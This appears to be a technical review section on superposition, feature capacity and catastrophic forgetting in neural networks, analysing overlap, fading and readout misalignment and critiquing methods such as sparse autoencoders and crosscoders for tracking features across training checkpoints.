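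A layer with *m* units can have only *m* directions at right angles to one another, but a network can store more features than that if they overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. One network had to pass five features through two units and then reconstruct them. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. It kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each feature was absent from 90% of the inputs. An active feature also produces a faint signal for the features it overlaps, but rare features seldom occur together, and nonlinear units can filter out faint signals. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a partial phase, in which the represented features overlap and outnumber the dimensions but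 other features are still missing.

Allocated capacity measures how much of a dimension a feature has to itself:

*C*ᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)².

The sum runs over all features, including *i* itself. Capacity is 1 if no other feature overlaps with φᵢ, and 0 if φᵢ has zero length. Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity a feature's dimensionality. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions. In the pentagon, five features share two dimensions equally, so each has a capacity of 2/5.

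*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) works out how a simple network should divide its capacity to minimize its loss. The most important features get a full dimension each, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important get none. After a change of task, an old feature that responds to the new inputs but doesn't help with them belongs in the last group.

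### Overlap, fading and misalignment in two dimensions

Two features at right angles, each with a vector of length 1, both have a capacity of 1. If feature 2 turns until it is 60 degrees from feature 1, their dot product becomes 0.5, and each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If feature 1 then shrinks to half its length, its dot product with itself is 0.25, and so is its dot product with feature 2. Its capacity falls to 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.0625) = 0.5, and feature 2's rises to 0.94.

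Masip and colleagues call the first change overlap and the second fading. Fading reduces a feature's capacity only if features already overlap, because a short vector that overlaps with no others still has its own dimension. A feature can also lose capacity without changing, if the vector of an overlapping feature grows longer. Readout misalignment is a mismatch between a feature vector and the readout that earlier training fitted to it, and it can occur even when the feature has full capacity.

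The table shows how these changes affect the two features. The old readout takes the first unit's activation, which initially equals *f*₁. The CKA scores compare the new activations with the original ones, for uncorrelated *f*₁ and *f*₂ with equal variance. The last column gives the length of the shortest new readout that recovers *f*₁ exactly. Longer readouts amplify noise more.

| Change | Capacity of feature 1 | CKA | Old readout gives | Length of new readout |
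|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 | *f*₁ | 1 |
| Both features turn 90° together | 1 | 1.00 | −*f*₂ | 1 |
| Feature 1 halves | 1 | 0.86 | ½*f*₁ | 2 |
| Feature 2 turns to 60° from feature 1 | 0.8 | 0.89 | *f*₁ + ½*f*₂ | 1.15 |
| Same turn, then feature 1 halves | 0.5 | 0.81 | ½*f*₁ + ½*f*₂ | 2.31 |
| Feature 1 vanishes | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | none |

CKA gives similar scores to fading (0.86) and overlap (0.89). It gives a perfect score to the joint rotation, even though the old readout reads the wrong feature afterward. The capacity column separates fading from overlap better, but it doesn't detect the joint rotation either. Detecting it requires comparing the feature vector with the old readout.

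Masip and colleagues claim that realigning the readout can repair misalignment if a feature keeps its full capacity, but that damage from lost capacity is irrecoverable. The second claim is too strong. In the table, a new readout recovers feature 1 exactly even at a capacity of 0.5, although it amplifies noise 2.31 times as much as the original readout.

The reason is that capacity, as Scherlis and colleagues interpret it in a footnote, is the squared correlation between a feature and its readout when the readout points along the feature's own vector. A refitted readout can instead point at right angles to the competing feature. This stops working when there are more features than dimensions, and overlap then causes a loss that no linear readout can fully repair. With a third feature in the same plane, for example, an exact readout of feature 1 would have to be at right angles to two different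 directions, which is impossible in two dimensions.

### How training moves a feature

To find out when these changes happen, Masip and colleagues analysed a small linear network they call the feature-reader model. It takes the feature activations directly as input and outputs *ŷ* = *w*·*a*, where *w* is a separate readout for each task. Training adjusts both the readout and the feature vectors to reduce the loss ½(*ŷ* − *y*)², where *y* is the correct answer.

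The update for a feature vector takes three steps.

1. A small change δ in φᵢ changes the output by *f*ᵢ(*x*) times *w*·δ. The gradient of the loss for one input is therefore (*ŷ* − *y*) *f*ᵢ(*x*) *w*.
2. Averaging over the new task's inputs gives *g*ᵢ*w*, where *g*ᵢ is the average of the error times the feature's activation. Writing out *ŷ* gives *g*ᵢ = Σⱼ γⱼ*M*ᵢⱼ − βᵢ. Here γⱼ = *w*·φⱼ is how strongly the readout responds to feature *j*, *M*ᵢⱼ is the average of *f*ᵢ*f*ⱼ, and βᵢ is the average of *yf*ᵢ, which Masip and colleagues call the feature's contribution to the task.
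3. Gradient descent with learning rate η moves the vector by Δφᵢ = −η*g*ᵢ*w*.

Every feature vector therefore moves along the same line, the direction of the new readout. The readout moves too, by −η times the sum of all the *g*ᵢφᵢ.

In the best case, the new task never activates the old task's features. For those features, every *M*ᵢⱼ and βᵢ is zero, so *g*ᵢ is zero and their vectors don't change. Their capacity can still fall if new features turn towards them. This overlap does no harm on old-task inputs if the two sets of features never occur together, but the capacity formula still includes it.

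If the new task does activate an old feature, the effect on that feature depends on what the task requires. Suppose an old feature has the vector (1, 0), and the old readout, also (1, 0), gives 1 when the feature is fully active. For simplicity, suppose also that the new readout stays fixed at (0.6, 0.8) and no other feature is active. Training then moves the feature vector until the new readout gives the correct answer.

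| Correct answer in the new task | Final feature vector | Length | Old readout gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same contribution) | (1.24, 0.32) | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| 0 (uninformative) | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| −1 (opposed) | (0.04, −1.28) | 1.28 | 0.04 |

An uninformative feature fades because it loses the part of its vector that the new readout picks up. An opposed feature moves furthest, and the old readout almost stops responding to it, even though the feature ends up stronger than before. Even a feature that keeps its role causes an error, because it grows and the old readout overestimates it. In all three rows, refitting the readout would correct these errors.

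If a second new readout, at right angles to the first, also had to give zero, it would remove the rest of the uninformative feature. In general, with *p* independent readouts in *m* dimensions, a feature can remain unaffected only in the other *m* − *p* dimensions. Masip and colleagues therefore expected more readouts to cause more forgetting, and their simulations confirmed this.

Weight decay removes the protection that inactive features have in the best case, because it shrinks every weight at each step, whether or not the task uses it. But it may help old tasks indirectly. In the theory of Lanzillotta and colleagues, it limits growth in the current classes' activations that would make the old classes harder to separate.

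Lanzillotta and colleagues also measured something close to the uninformative case in real image classifiers. Shortly after a switch between CIFAR-100 tasks without replay, the average activations of old classes had almost no component left in the directions that separated the new classes. The same was true of classes the network had never trained on. We would expect this if training removes old features from the directions that the new readouts use. But those directions also change at the switch, so the old activations may have moved less than the measurement suggests.

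### Shared readouts and deeper networks

When all tasks share one output layer, as in class-incremental learning, the old classes' readouts also take part in training, with a target score of zero for every old class on every new image. This adds a term to the update that pushes any feature active in the new task away from those readouts. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the size of the push depends on the probability the network assigns to the old class, so it becomes negligible once the network confidently rejects the old classes. Masip and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy may therefore cause milder forgetting than squared error.

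In a network with more than one layer, training on a new feature can move an old one even if the old one is never active. Suppose feature *i* has the vector *u*ᵢ after the first layer, and a second layer with weights *V* turns it into φᵢ = *Vu*ᵢ. Training on a new feature *j* changes *V*, which moves φᵢ by −η*g*ⱼ(*u*ⱼ·*u*ᵢ)*w*. The old feature stays where it is only if *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ are at right angles. Ramasesh and colleagues found the same dependence on overlap in their network with frozen features.

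Masip and colleagues tested the effect of depth by adding linear layers to the model, which does not change the range of functions it can compute. Deeper versions lost nearly all of the old features' capacity when tasks shared uninformative features. When tasks shared no active features, the old features lost little capacity, but their vectors grew and the old readouts misread them. Masip and colleagues conjecture that fading becomes more likely with depth because any single layer can weaken a feature, while keeping its direction requires coordination among all the layers.

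### What the simulations found

The main simulations had 80 features, 20 dimensions and five tasks, each with five readouts. Each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, so in tasks that used all the features about eight were active at once. Because the total capacity can't exceed 20, capacity could average at most 0.25 per feature. Masip and colleagues trained on 100,000 artificial inputs per task for 10,000 epochs and averaged the results over five random seeds.

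Masip and colleagues varied how many active features the tasks shared and how similar the features' contributions were. The forgetting score is the share of original performance lost on earlier tasks, so 0.36 means a loss of 36%. They describe this as a loss of accuracy, although the tasks involve predicting numbers rather than classes.

| Shared features | Contributions | Forgetting, old readout | Forgetting, refitted probe |
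|---|---|---|---|
| None | any | near 0 | – |
| Half | halfway between opposed and identical | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| All | opposed | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| All | uninformative | 0.36 | – |
| All | identical | 0.21 | near 0 |

Replacing the old readout with a new probe removed more than half of the forgetting in the second row, about half in the third, and nearly all in the last. In the last row, CKA stayed high because the features kept their arrangement, but their vectors had grown by about 44% on average, and the old readouts were calibrated to the shorter vectors. CKA ignores uniform growth by design, so it couldn't have detected the main cause of this loss.

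In the formal analysis's corollary on worst cases, opposed contributions are the worst because they make *g*ᵢ largest, but in the simulations uninformative features produced slightly more forgetting. Masip and colleagues explain that training on a task gives no incentive to preserve a feature the task can't use, whereas opposed features remain in use. The difference between 0.33 and 0.36 is small for five seeds. The formula also describes plain gradient descent, while the simulations used Adam, which can turn a small but persistent gradient into a large change.

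Other theories also disagree about which case is worst, as Masip and colleagues summarize them. *Towards Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and Liu, 2025) traces forgetting to old features that return strongly but are uncorrelated with the new labels. *Understanding the Forgetting of (Replay-based) Continual Learning via Feature Learning* (Wan, Ren and colleagues, 2025) finds that opposed tasks are the most harmful.

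It is harder to explain why opposed contributions caused more forgetting than identical ones. If a new task exactly reverses every contribution, a new readout can learn the task by reversing its sign. If new readouts start from random weights with no preferred sign, the feature vectors should on average move as they do when the contributions are identical. The gap between 0.33 and 0.21 must therefore come from something else, perhaps how the readouts start or how the opposed tasks were constructed. Opposition should matter more when tasks share a readout, because that readout can't reverse its sign without also reversing its answers on the old task.

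Masip and colleagues present the non-monotonic pattern as an explanation for earlier findings, including those of Ramasesh and colleagues, that forgetting peaks when tasks are moderately similar. The pattern fits these findings in the sense that there is less forgetting when tasks share no features, or use their features identically, than in the cases in between.

The opposed case also shows a weakness of capacity as a measure. Probe performance fell by 16% even though the features' capacity had risen and their vectors were about 44% longer. Capacity squares each dot product, so it is the same whether two features point the same way or in opposite directions. Suppose two features both have the vector (1, 0). Each has a capacity of 0.5, and a readout can recover *f*₁ + *f*₂ but not *f*₁ − *f*₂. If one of them flips to (−1, 0), both capacities are still 0.5, but a readout can now recover only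 the difference. A task that depended on the sum would lose everything without any change in capacity. Masip and colleagues give a similar explanation, in which new training repacks the features and ruins the combination the old task needs.

For reasons like these, they present their measures as complements to CKA and linear probes rather than replacements. A probe shows whether the old answer is still available, and if it isn't, the feature measures suggest why.

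### Are features really single directions?

The formula for capacity gives each feature one direction, but some features seem to need more. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that two models use this circle to do arithmetic with days. The paper treats the circle as a single two-dimensional feature because it can't be divided into parts that vary independently or never occur together.

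More recent work makes the circle look less continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the model uses positions between two days to represent anything, such as a time of day. Mentioning a clock time turned a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. When a prompt could have meant either of two days, the activation mostly became shorter instead of moving between them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

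Seven separate directions fit the framework better than a continuous ring does, but their capacities would still be misleading. Seven evenly spaced vectors of equal length in a plane each have a capacity of only 2/7, or about 0.29. Yet if only one day is active at a time, picking the direction that matches best always identifies the right day. If later training rotated the whole circle, this would count as seven rotated features under the framework, even though their arrangement had not changed. Masip and colleagues acknowledge multidimensional features as an exception. They also assume that features remain linear during continual learning, which may not hold for a fading feature.

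### Features that an encoder has to learn

The feature-reader model adjusts feature vectors directly, but an ordinary network can change them only through weights that many features share. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) studies a setup closer to an ordinary network. A fixed random network turned known features into signals, and a second network had to learn to classify the signals. Two versions of the experiment used 50 features and required the second network to compress 2,000-dimensional signals into nine or five dimensions. The tasks used separate sets of features, and training included replay.

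Wasilewski and colleagues found a feature's vector at any moment by feeding the network a signal containing only that feature. They recorded the vector's length, *R*, and its overlap with other features, *S*, which is the sum of the squared projections of all the other feature vectors onto its direction. Features with short vectors and high overlap lost strength fastest, while strong features retained their strength well even with high overlap. Overlap generally grew during training, apart from brief dips when a new task began.

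These two measurements together determine allocated capacity, *R*²/(*R*² + *S*). The vulnerable features were therefore those with low capacity, so the measure seems useful even when a network has to learn its features. It could be used to predict which features are likely to fade next, as well as to describe those that already have.

The equations that Wasilewski and colleagues fitted to the changes in vector length had different terms in different runs, although the signs of the main effects were stable. They didn't measure whether the shrinking of features reduced accuracy. The experiment also can't test the prediction that unused features stay safe, because replay keeps old features active during later tasks.

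In both studies, the researchers knew every feature in advance because they had created the data. In a trained network, they have to estimate the features first, as Masip and colleagues did in a case study of a vision transformer. Errors in these estimates affect the capacity formula, because its denominator includes every feature in the layer. A feature with a capacity of 0.5 would appear to have a capacity of 1 if the analysis missed the only other feature that overlapped with it.

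## Following features with sparse dictionaries and crosscoders

Researchers have to find a trained network's features before they can measure overlap, fading or misalignment. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a separate model trained to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A sparse autoencoder describes one checkpoint, so to follow a feature through training, researchers also need a way to identify the same feature at later checkpoints.

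### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the activations *a*(*x*) into a longer list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns that list back into activations:

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*W*_enc *a*(*x*) + *b*_enc), *â*(*x*) = *W*_dec *f*(*x*) + *b*_dec.

The entry *f*ᵢ(*x*) estimates how strongly feature *i* is present in the input. Column *i* of *W*_dec, written *d*ᵢ here, estimates the feature's vector. The function *g* sets negative entries to zero. For a photograph of a truck on a road, the dictionary might rewrite the activations as 2.1 times a wheel direction plus 0.8 times an asphalt direction.

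Training minimizes the difference between *a*(*x*) and *â*(*x*) plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of *f*(*x*), which pushes most of them to zero. A common alternative, TopK, keeps only the *k* largest entries for each input. Neither version uses labels, so researchers have to infer a feature's meaning from the inputs that activate it most.

There are three main ways to follow these features over time. They hold different things fixed, so they tend to make different mistakes.

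| Method | Held fixed | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary per checkpoint, then matching | The test inputs and the matching rule | A poor match looks like a lost feature |
| One frozen dictionary | The directions that the encoder reads | A feature that has turned looks lost, and a new one has no entry |
| One shared dictionary (crosscoder) | Each feature's activation on each input | A feature that responds to fewer inputs looks weaker |

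### One dictionary per checkpoint

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAE-Track, which trains a series of sparse autoencoders. Each one starts from the weights of the one before, so a feature should keep its position in the dictionary, and each autoencoder after the first needs less than a twentieth of the usual training steps. The main results come from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training.

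To see when a feature forms, Xu and colleagues took the inputs that activate it most at the final checkpoint, typically 25 of them. At each earlier checkpoint, they measured how similar the network's activations for these inputs were to one another, compared with activations for random inputs. Features for single words or word fragments scored high from the start, and features for broader concepts formed gradually. The features' directions kept drifting after the features formed, and settled only late in training. A feature can therefore keep its meaning while its direction moves away from a readout fitted earlier.

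Xu and colleagues report tests suggesting that SAE-Track itself didn't produce the convergence they saw. But the method doesn't tie each dictionary position to one feature. Some positions changed meaning during training, and it is hard to know whether the network's feature changed or the autoencoder reused the position. SAE-Track also assumes that activations change little between neighbouring checkpoints, which is risky just after a switch to a new task.

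In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) instead trained independent sparse autoencoders on seven checkpoints and four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, then matched their features. They ran the same 20,000 text positions through each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and computed the correlation *r* between every old feature's activations and every new feature's. They chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation and accepted a pair only if *r* was at least 0.5. They counted an old feature as dead if it had no accepted partner.

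Features that fired on a wider range of inputs were much more likely to survive. Stecher and colleagues ranked the features at step 1,000 by the entropy of their firing, which is high when activity is spread over many inputs. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the top quarter survived to the final step, 143,000, compared with 0.6% of the bottom quarter. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38% and 0.4%.

About 50 features in each model were stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after the start. Stecher and colleagues call these persistent carriers. Removing them all at once raised the loss of Pythia-160M by 0.90 nats, compared with 0.57 nats when a similar number of shorter-lived features of the same type were removed, though the confidence intervals overlap. The difference was clearer in Pythia-410M, where the loss rose by 0.52 nats compared with 0.14.

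At step 1,000, the carriers' firing patterns were already close to their final form, but their directions were still almost unrelated to the final ones. Putting the step-1,000 directions into the final dictionary raised Pythia-160M's loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the carriers. This agrees with the late drift in SAE-Track. Matching features by direction would therefore have missed most carriers early in training.

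### What the matching threshold does

A correlation of 0.5 is a fairly loose standard, since one feature's activations then account for only a quarter of the variance in the other's. Chains of matches are looser still, because if feature A correlates at 0.5 with B, and B at 0.5 with C, the correlation between A and C could be as low as −0.5. Ruling out a negative correlation after two links would require a threshold of about 0.71. The carriers probably don't have the chaining problem, because Stecher and colleagues also compared them directly with their final firing patterns.

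Raising the threshold causes the opposite error, because the matching misses more genuine partners. A feature alive at step 1,000 has to match five times in a row to be counted as surviving to the end. If the matching missed a genuine partner 10% of the time, only 59% of features would appear to survive even if none had died. The 43% survival rate corresponds to an average of 84% of features matching at each comparison, and the 0.6% rate to 36%. Some of the difference between the two groups may come from measurement noise, because correlations are noisier for features that fire on few of the test inputs.

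Independently trained dictionaries contain different features even when the network hasn't changed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random seed. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. TopK autoencoders, the type Stecher and colleagues used, depended more on the seed than those trained with a sparsity penalty.

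That 30% isn't directly comparable with the survival rates because it depends on a different matching rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows Paulo and Belrose's approach, compares the features' weights rather than their activations and uses a cutoff of 0.7. The best baseline for a survival rate would come from training two dictionaries on the same checkpoint and matching their features by the rule used for the survival rate, since any "deaths" between the two would be errors.

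Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) address the seed problem in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while each unstable feature has little effect by itself. The unstable features aren't just noise, though, because groups of them can span the same small subspace under every seed, even as each dictionary divides it into different directions. For such features, following the subspace makes more sense than following any single direction.

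Researchers can also compare checkpoints without matching individual features. Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, trained separate dictionaries at six checkpoints of a Japanese-English model and compared the proportions of different kinds of features. Features for single words became common first, and features for broader concepts later. This method avoids matching errors, but it can't show what happened to any one feature.

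### A frozen dictionary as a coordinate system

Matching becomes unnecessary if every checkpoint uses the same dictionary. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, took sparse autoencoders trained on a language model before it learned any new tasks and froze them. They define the drift of feature *i* as its average change over a set of inputs,

*d*ᵢ = average of |*f*ᵢ(now) − *f*ᵢ(reference)|,

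where the reference is usually the feature's activation in the original model. The average covers every position in each text. This measure doesn't distinguish gains from losses, so a feature that rises from 1 to 2 has the same drift as one that falls from 1 to 0.

Ning and colleagues used drift as a training penalty as well as a measurement. One version, which stores no old data, penalizes drift in features the new task doesn't use and requires the features the task does use to change by a minimum amount. The replay version stores hidden states from 200 training texts per old task and keeps every feature close to its old value on them.

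They tested both versions on Gemma-2 9B with a sequence of eight tasks that included summarization, arithmetic and code completion. The table gives the average final score across all tasks and the average change in each task's score since the model learned it, over three seeds. SAE-FD is another method that preserves feature activations on stored data, and O-LoRA gives each task its own extra parameters.

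| Method | Final score | Change since learning |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.379 | −0.185 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.524 | −0.060 |
| Feature penalty, no old data | 0.539 | −0.041 |
| Feature penalty with replay | 0.559 | −0.012 |
| SAE-FD | 0.565 | −0.025 |
| O-LoRA | 0.627 | −0.021 |

Limiting drift clearly reduced forgetting here, whereas Si and Qin found that an extra drift penalty made little difference to a network that already used replay. But the replay version constrains all 16,384 dictionary features, which nearly holds the layer's whole hidden state in place. Its success therefore doesn't show which features matter, or that penalizing the raw activations would have worked less well. The version without old data beat elastic weight consolidation, but by no more than one standard deviation.

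In an ablation with a single seed, penalizing drift alone raised the final score from 0.351 to 0.480. Also requiring some features to change raised it further, to 0.538, and the model kept more of its earlier performance. So the total amount of drift is a poor guide to harm, and it matters which features move.

Ning and colleagues also looked for evidence that features are a better unit to protect than weights. They calculated how much protecting one task would restrict another task's features, as a ratio to how much it would restrict the protected task's own. Protecting weights gave ratios of 0.91 on these eight tasks and 0.96 on a set of biomedical ones, so it was hardly selective. Protecting features gave ratios of 0.43 and 0.61.

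The main weakness of a frozen dictionary is that it has no entries for features the network learns later. A new feature may show up as faint activity in old entries that point in similar directions, or only in the reconstruction error, which the drift measure leaves out. The dictionary also misses some information from the start. Ning and colleagues found that the public autoencoders for Llama-3.1 8B reconstructed only about 57% of the variance in the activations on their data, so the team trained its own, which reached about 90%. Reporting the reconstruction error at every checkpoint would show whether the dictionary was going out of date.

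### Turned features that look lost

A frozen dictionary can also make a rotated feature look lost. Suppose an entry measures the first unit of a layer and outputs zero for any value below 0.4. If a feature of strength 1 rotates 75 degrees away from that unit, the measured value falls to 0.26 and the entry outputs zero, although the feature is as strong as before.

In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens in image classifiers. After each task, they fitted a sparse autoencoder to a ResNet and froze the autoencoder. After later tasks, they passed the network's new activations through it twice, once directly and once after a linear map that brought them as close as possible to the old ones.

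In the two-task CIFAR-10 version, ordinary training reduced accuracy on the first task from 93.3% to 66.9%. Many of the first task's features no longer counted as active when the frozen encoder was applied directly to the new activations, but a large share were active again after the linear map. On a two-task set of small ImageNet photographs, almost no features were still missing after the map with Learning without Forgetting, a method that trains the network to keep its earlier outputs. Over a sequence of ten tasks, more features disappeared as training went on, and for most methods the map restored slightly fewer of them.

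Like a linear probe, the linear map needs images from the old task and might rebuild a missing feature from other features the network learned elsewhere. Applying the same map to a network that never learned the old task would show how much of the recovery is real retention.

Filus and colleagues also report that no feature was completely lost, but their standard for complete loss is extremely strict. They trained a classifier to detect each missing feature and counted the feature as lost only if the classifier's F1 score was zero, meaning it didn't correctly detect the feature in any image. They acknowledge that a feature with a very low score may be only marginally recoverable.

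Researchers can fit new dictionaries as the network learns, but then they need to keep the old ones, or something derived from them. Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, fitted a new autoencoder to stored examples after each task and penalized changes in the directions its encoder was most sensitive to. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks with a pretrained vision transformer, final accuracy was 27.6% when they kept only the latest constraints and 51.4% when they kept the constraints from every task. This is consistent with the idea that a dictionary fitted late can't protect features that have already changed, although keeping all the constraints also means storing more old examples.

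### Crosscoders

Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to compare layers or models using one shared dictionary. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies the idea to the checkpoints of a language model, partly to avoid the errors of matching separate dictionaries.

For checkpoints *c* = 1, 2, …, a crosscoder combines all the activations for an input into one list of feature activations, then reconstructs each checkpoint separately:

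*f*(*x*) = *g*(Σ_*c* *E*_*c* *a*_*c*(*x*) + *b*), *â*_*c*(*x*) = *D*_*c* *f*(*x*) + *b*_*c*.

*E*_*c* and *D*_*c* are the encoder and decoder weights for checkpoint *c*. A feature has one activation per input, shared by all the checkpoints, but a separate decoder vector *d*_*i,c* for each one. If the vector turns between two checkpoints, the feature has rotated, and if it gets shorter, the feature has apparently faded. The usual loss for one input is

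*L* = Σ_*c* ‖*a*_*c*(*x*) − *â*_*c*(*x*)‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) Σ_*c* ‖*d*_*i,c*‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second encourages sparse activations and short decoder vectors, so a feature's decoder vector should have near-zero length at any checkpoint where the feature isn't needed for reconstruction.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to study how language models learn grammar. They chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations changed noticeably. For Pythia-1B, these came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of training. Between the first and third, accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from near chance to over 90%. They fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to groups of three checkpoints, and to pairs as a check. They did the same for OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B.

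The length of a decoder vector doesn't show whether the network uses the feature. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated each feature's indirect effect at each checkpoint, meaning how much setting it to zero would shift the model from the correct verb towards the wrong one. They approximated this effect from gradients. They then divided the size of the effect at one checkpoint by the sum of the sizes at all of them, which gives a score they call RelIE:

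RelIE_*c* = |IE_*c*| / Σ |IE|.

One feature in Pythia-1B responded to the word fragment "man". It scored 0.52 at 1 billion tokens, 0.01 at 4 billion and 0.46 at 286 billion, so it mattered at the first and last of these points but hardly at all at the second. At the same points, a feature for plural nouns that describe people scored 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and one for prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99.

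RelIE could help explain forgetting because it reflects how each checkpoint's own later layers use a feature. If the feature's vector keeps its length but its effect disappears, those layers have probably stopped using it. But the formula discards the sign and overall size of the effect, which a study of forgetting would need. Without the sign, a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another scores 0.5 at both. Bayazit and colleagues reduced the problem with size by analysing only the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. Reporting the original signed effects next to the ratios would solve both problems.

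### A vision transformer on Split CIFAR-10

Masip and colleagues used crosscoders to look for overlap, fading and misalignment in a real network. They trained a small vision transformer with six blocks and 128 units per layer on five two-class tasks, each with its own head. The tasks were dogs and trucks, cats and cars, horses and birds, frogs and deer, and airplanes and ships. They trained for 100 epochs per task without weight decay, which rules it out as a cause of fading.

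After the last task, they fitted a crosscoder to the checkpoints from the end of each task, using training images from all five. It had 192 features, of which at most six could be active at once. They repeated the experiment with four seeds and fitted a separate crosscoder for each. They measured a feature's importance by multiplying how well it predicted the answer by how strongly the head responded to it, and followed the five most important features for each task. Several of the first task's most important features seemed to respond to backgrounds such as asphalt and grass.

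Accuracy on each task fell as the network learned later ones. In the final block, the important features' vectors generally grew while the network trained on their task and shrank afterwards. However, they grew after the second task, probably because cats and cars use many of the same features as dogs and trucks. Overlap stayed fairly stable. The old heads also responded less to the features, which Masip and colleagues attribute to the shorter vectors rather than to rotation.

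To test for misalignment, Masip and colleagues built a new head for each old task by summing the features' current vectors, weighted by their original importance. If the features had only changed direction, this head should have restored the lost accuracy. It did so for the first task but helped only marginally with the others. They conclude that fading was the main cause of forgetting in this experiment.

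When all the tasks shared one output layer, the vectors shrank less sharply and the readout weakened more gradually, but overlap increased more when new tasks arrived. Masip and colleagues therefore suggest that overlap is a larger problem in class-incremental learning.

Masip and colleagues also examined the first and fourth blocks of the network with separate heads. Features there gained capacity and their vectors grew as training continued. They contrast this with earlier reports, including one by Ramasesh and colleagues, that early layers stay stable, but describe their own result as tentative.

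### Does the evidence show that fading caused the forgetting?

The five checkpoints are about 7,900 training steps apart, but accuracy on an old task can collapse within ten steps of a switch. The old heads might have stopped working early because the features changed direction, and the features might have faded only later, when they were no longer needed. Fading would then be partly a result of the task change, not the original cause of the errors. Masip and colleagues suggest using their measures on finer timescales around task switches.

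Fading also can't reduce accuracy by itself. A two-class head picks the class with the higher score. If every feature that contributes to the difference between the two scores shrinks by half and nothing else changes, the difference halves but keeps its sign, so the answer stays the same. A weaker signal causes errors only when something else outweighs it, such as noise, other features or a constant offset in the head. The shorter vectors are therefore at most part of the explanation.

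The rebuilt head's failure on four tasks is consistent with fading, but also with interference that a better readout would remove. The head reads each feature along the feature's own vector, so it doesn't cancel signals from overlapping features, as a newly fitted probe could. A more direct test would lengthen the faded features to their original size inside the network and check whether the old head recovers.

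### Fading that the crosscoder could create

The crosscoder's loss penalizes long decoder vectors, which could make features seem to fade when they haven't. If only one feature is active and it contributes a vector of length *s* to the activations, the crosscoder's best estimate of *s* under the loss above is *s* − λ/2, or zero if *s* is below λ/2. If λ is 1 and the true length falls from 2 to 0.75, the estimate falls from 1.5 to 0.25. A 63% drop then looks like an 83% drop, and a feature with a true length of 0.4 has an estimated length of zero.

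Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this kind of error, which they call complete shrinkage, happens in practice. They used a crosscoder with the usual penalty to compare the original version of Gemma 2 2B with the chat-trained version. The crosscoder had 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, because their vectors for the original model had almost no length.

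They tested how well each of these features, multiplied by the best-fitting factor, could explain the original model's activations. A factor near zero, relative to the chat model's, would mean that the feature was absent from the original model. Most of the 3,176 features failed this test.

Some failures had a different cause, which Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling. The penalty is the same for one shared feature with two vectors of length 1 as for two separate features with one such vector each. The crosscoder can therefore split a shared feature into a "chat" copy and an "original" copy. In a sequence of tasks, a feature split this way would seem to vanish at one checkpoint while an identical one appeared.

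Both problems nearly disappeared when Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a batch of inputs. Under that limit, a split feature takes up two places instead of one. They also tested the features' effects by adding them to the original model's activations and running the result through the rest of the chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the features that looked most specific to chat closed 50% of the gap in predictions over the start of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. With the penalty, the same ranking was not a good guide to which features mattered.

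Masip and colleagues' crosscoder is closer to the safer design, because it keeps only the six largest activations and its penalty coefficient is at most 0.001. With the loss above, a coefficient of 0.001 shortens a contribution by only 0.0005. Averaging the error over the layer's 128 units instead of summing it would raise this to 0.064, but even that would matter only if typical contributions were very small. Direct shrinkage is therefore probably not the main reason the vectors became shorter. Setting the penalty to zero would be an easy way to check, since the limit of six already keeps the activations sparse. *Learning to Read Out* leaves the decoder lengths unconstrained because it uses them to measure how features change.

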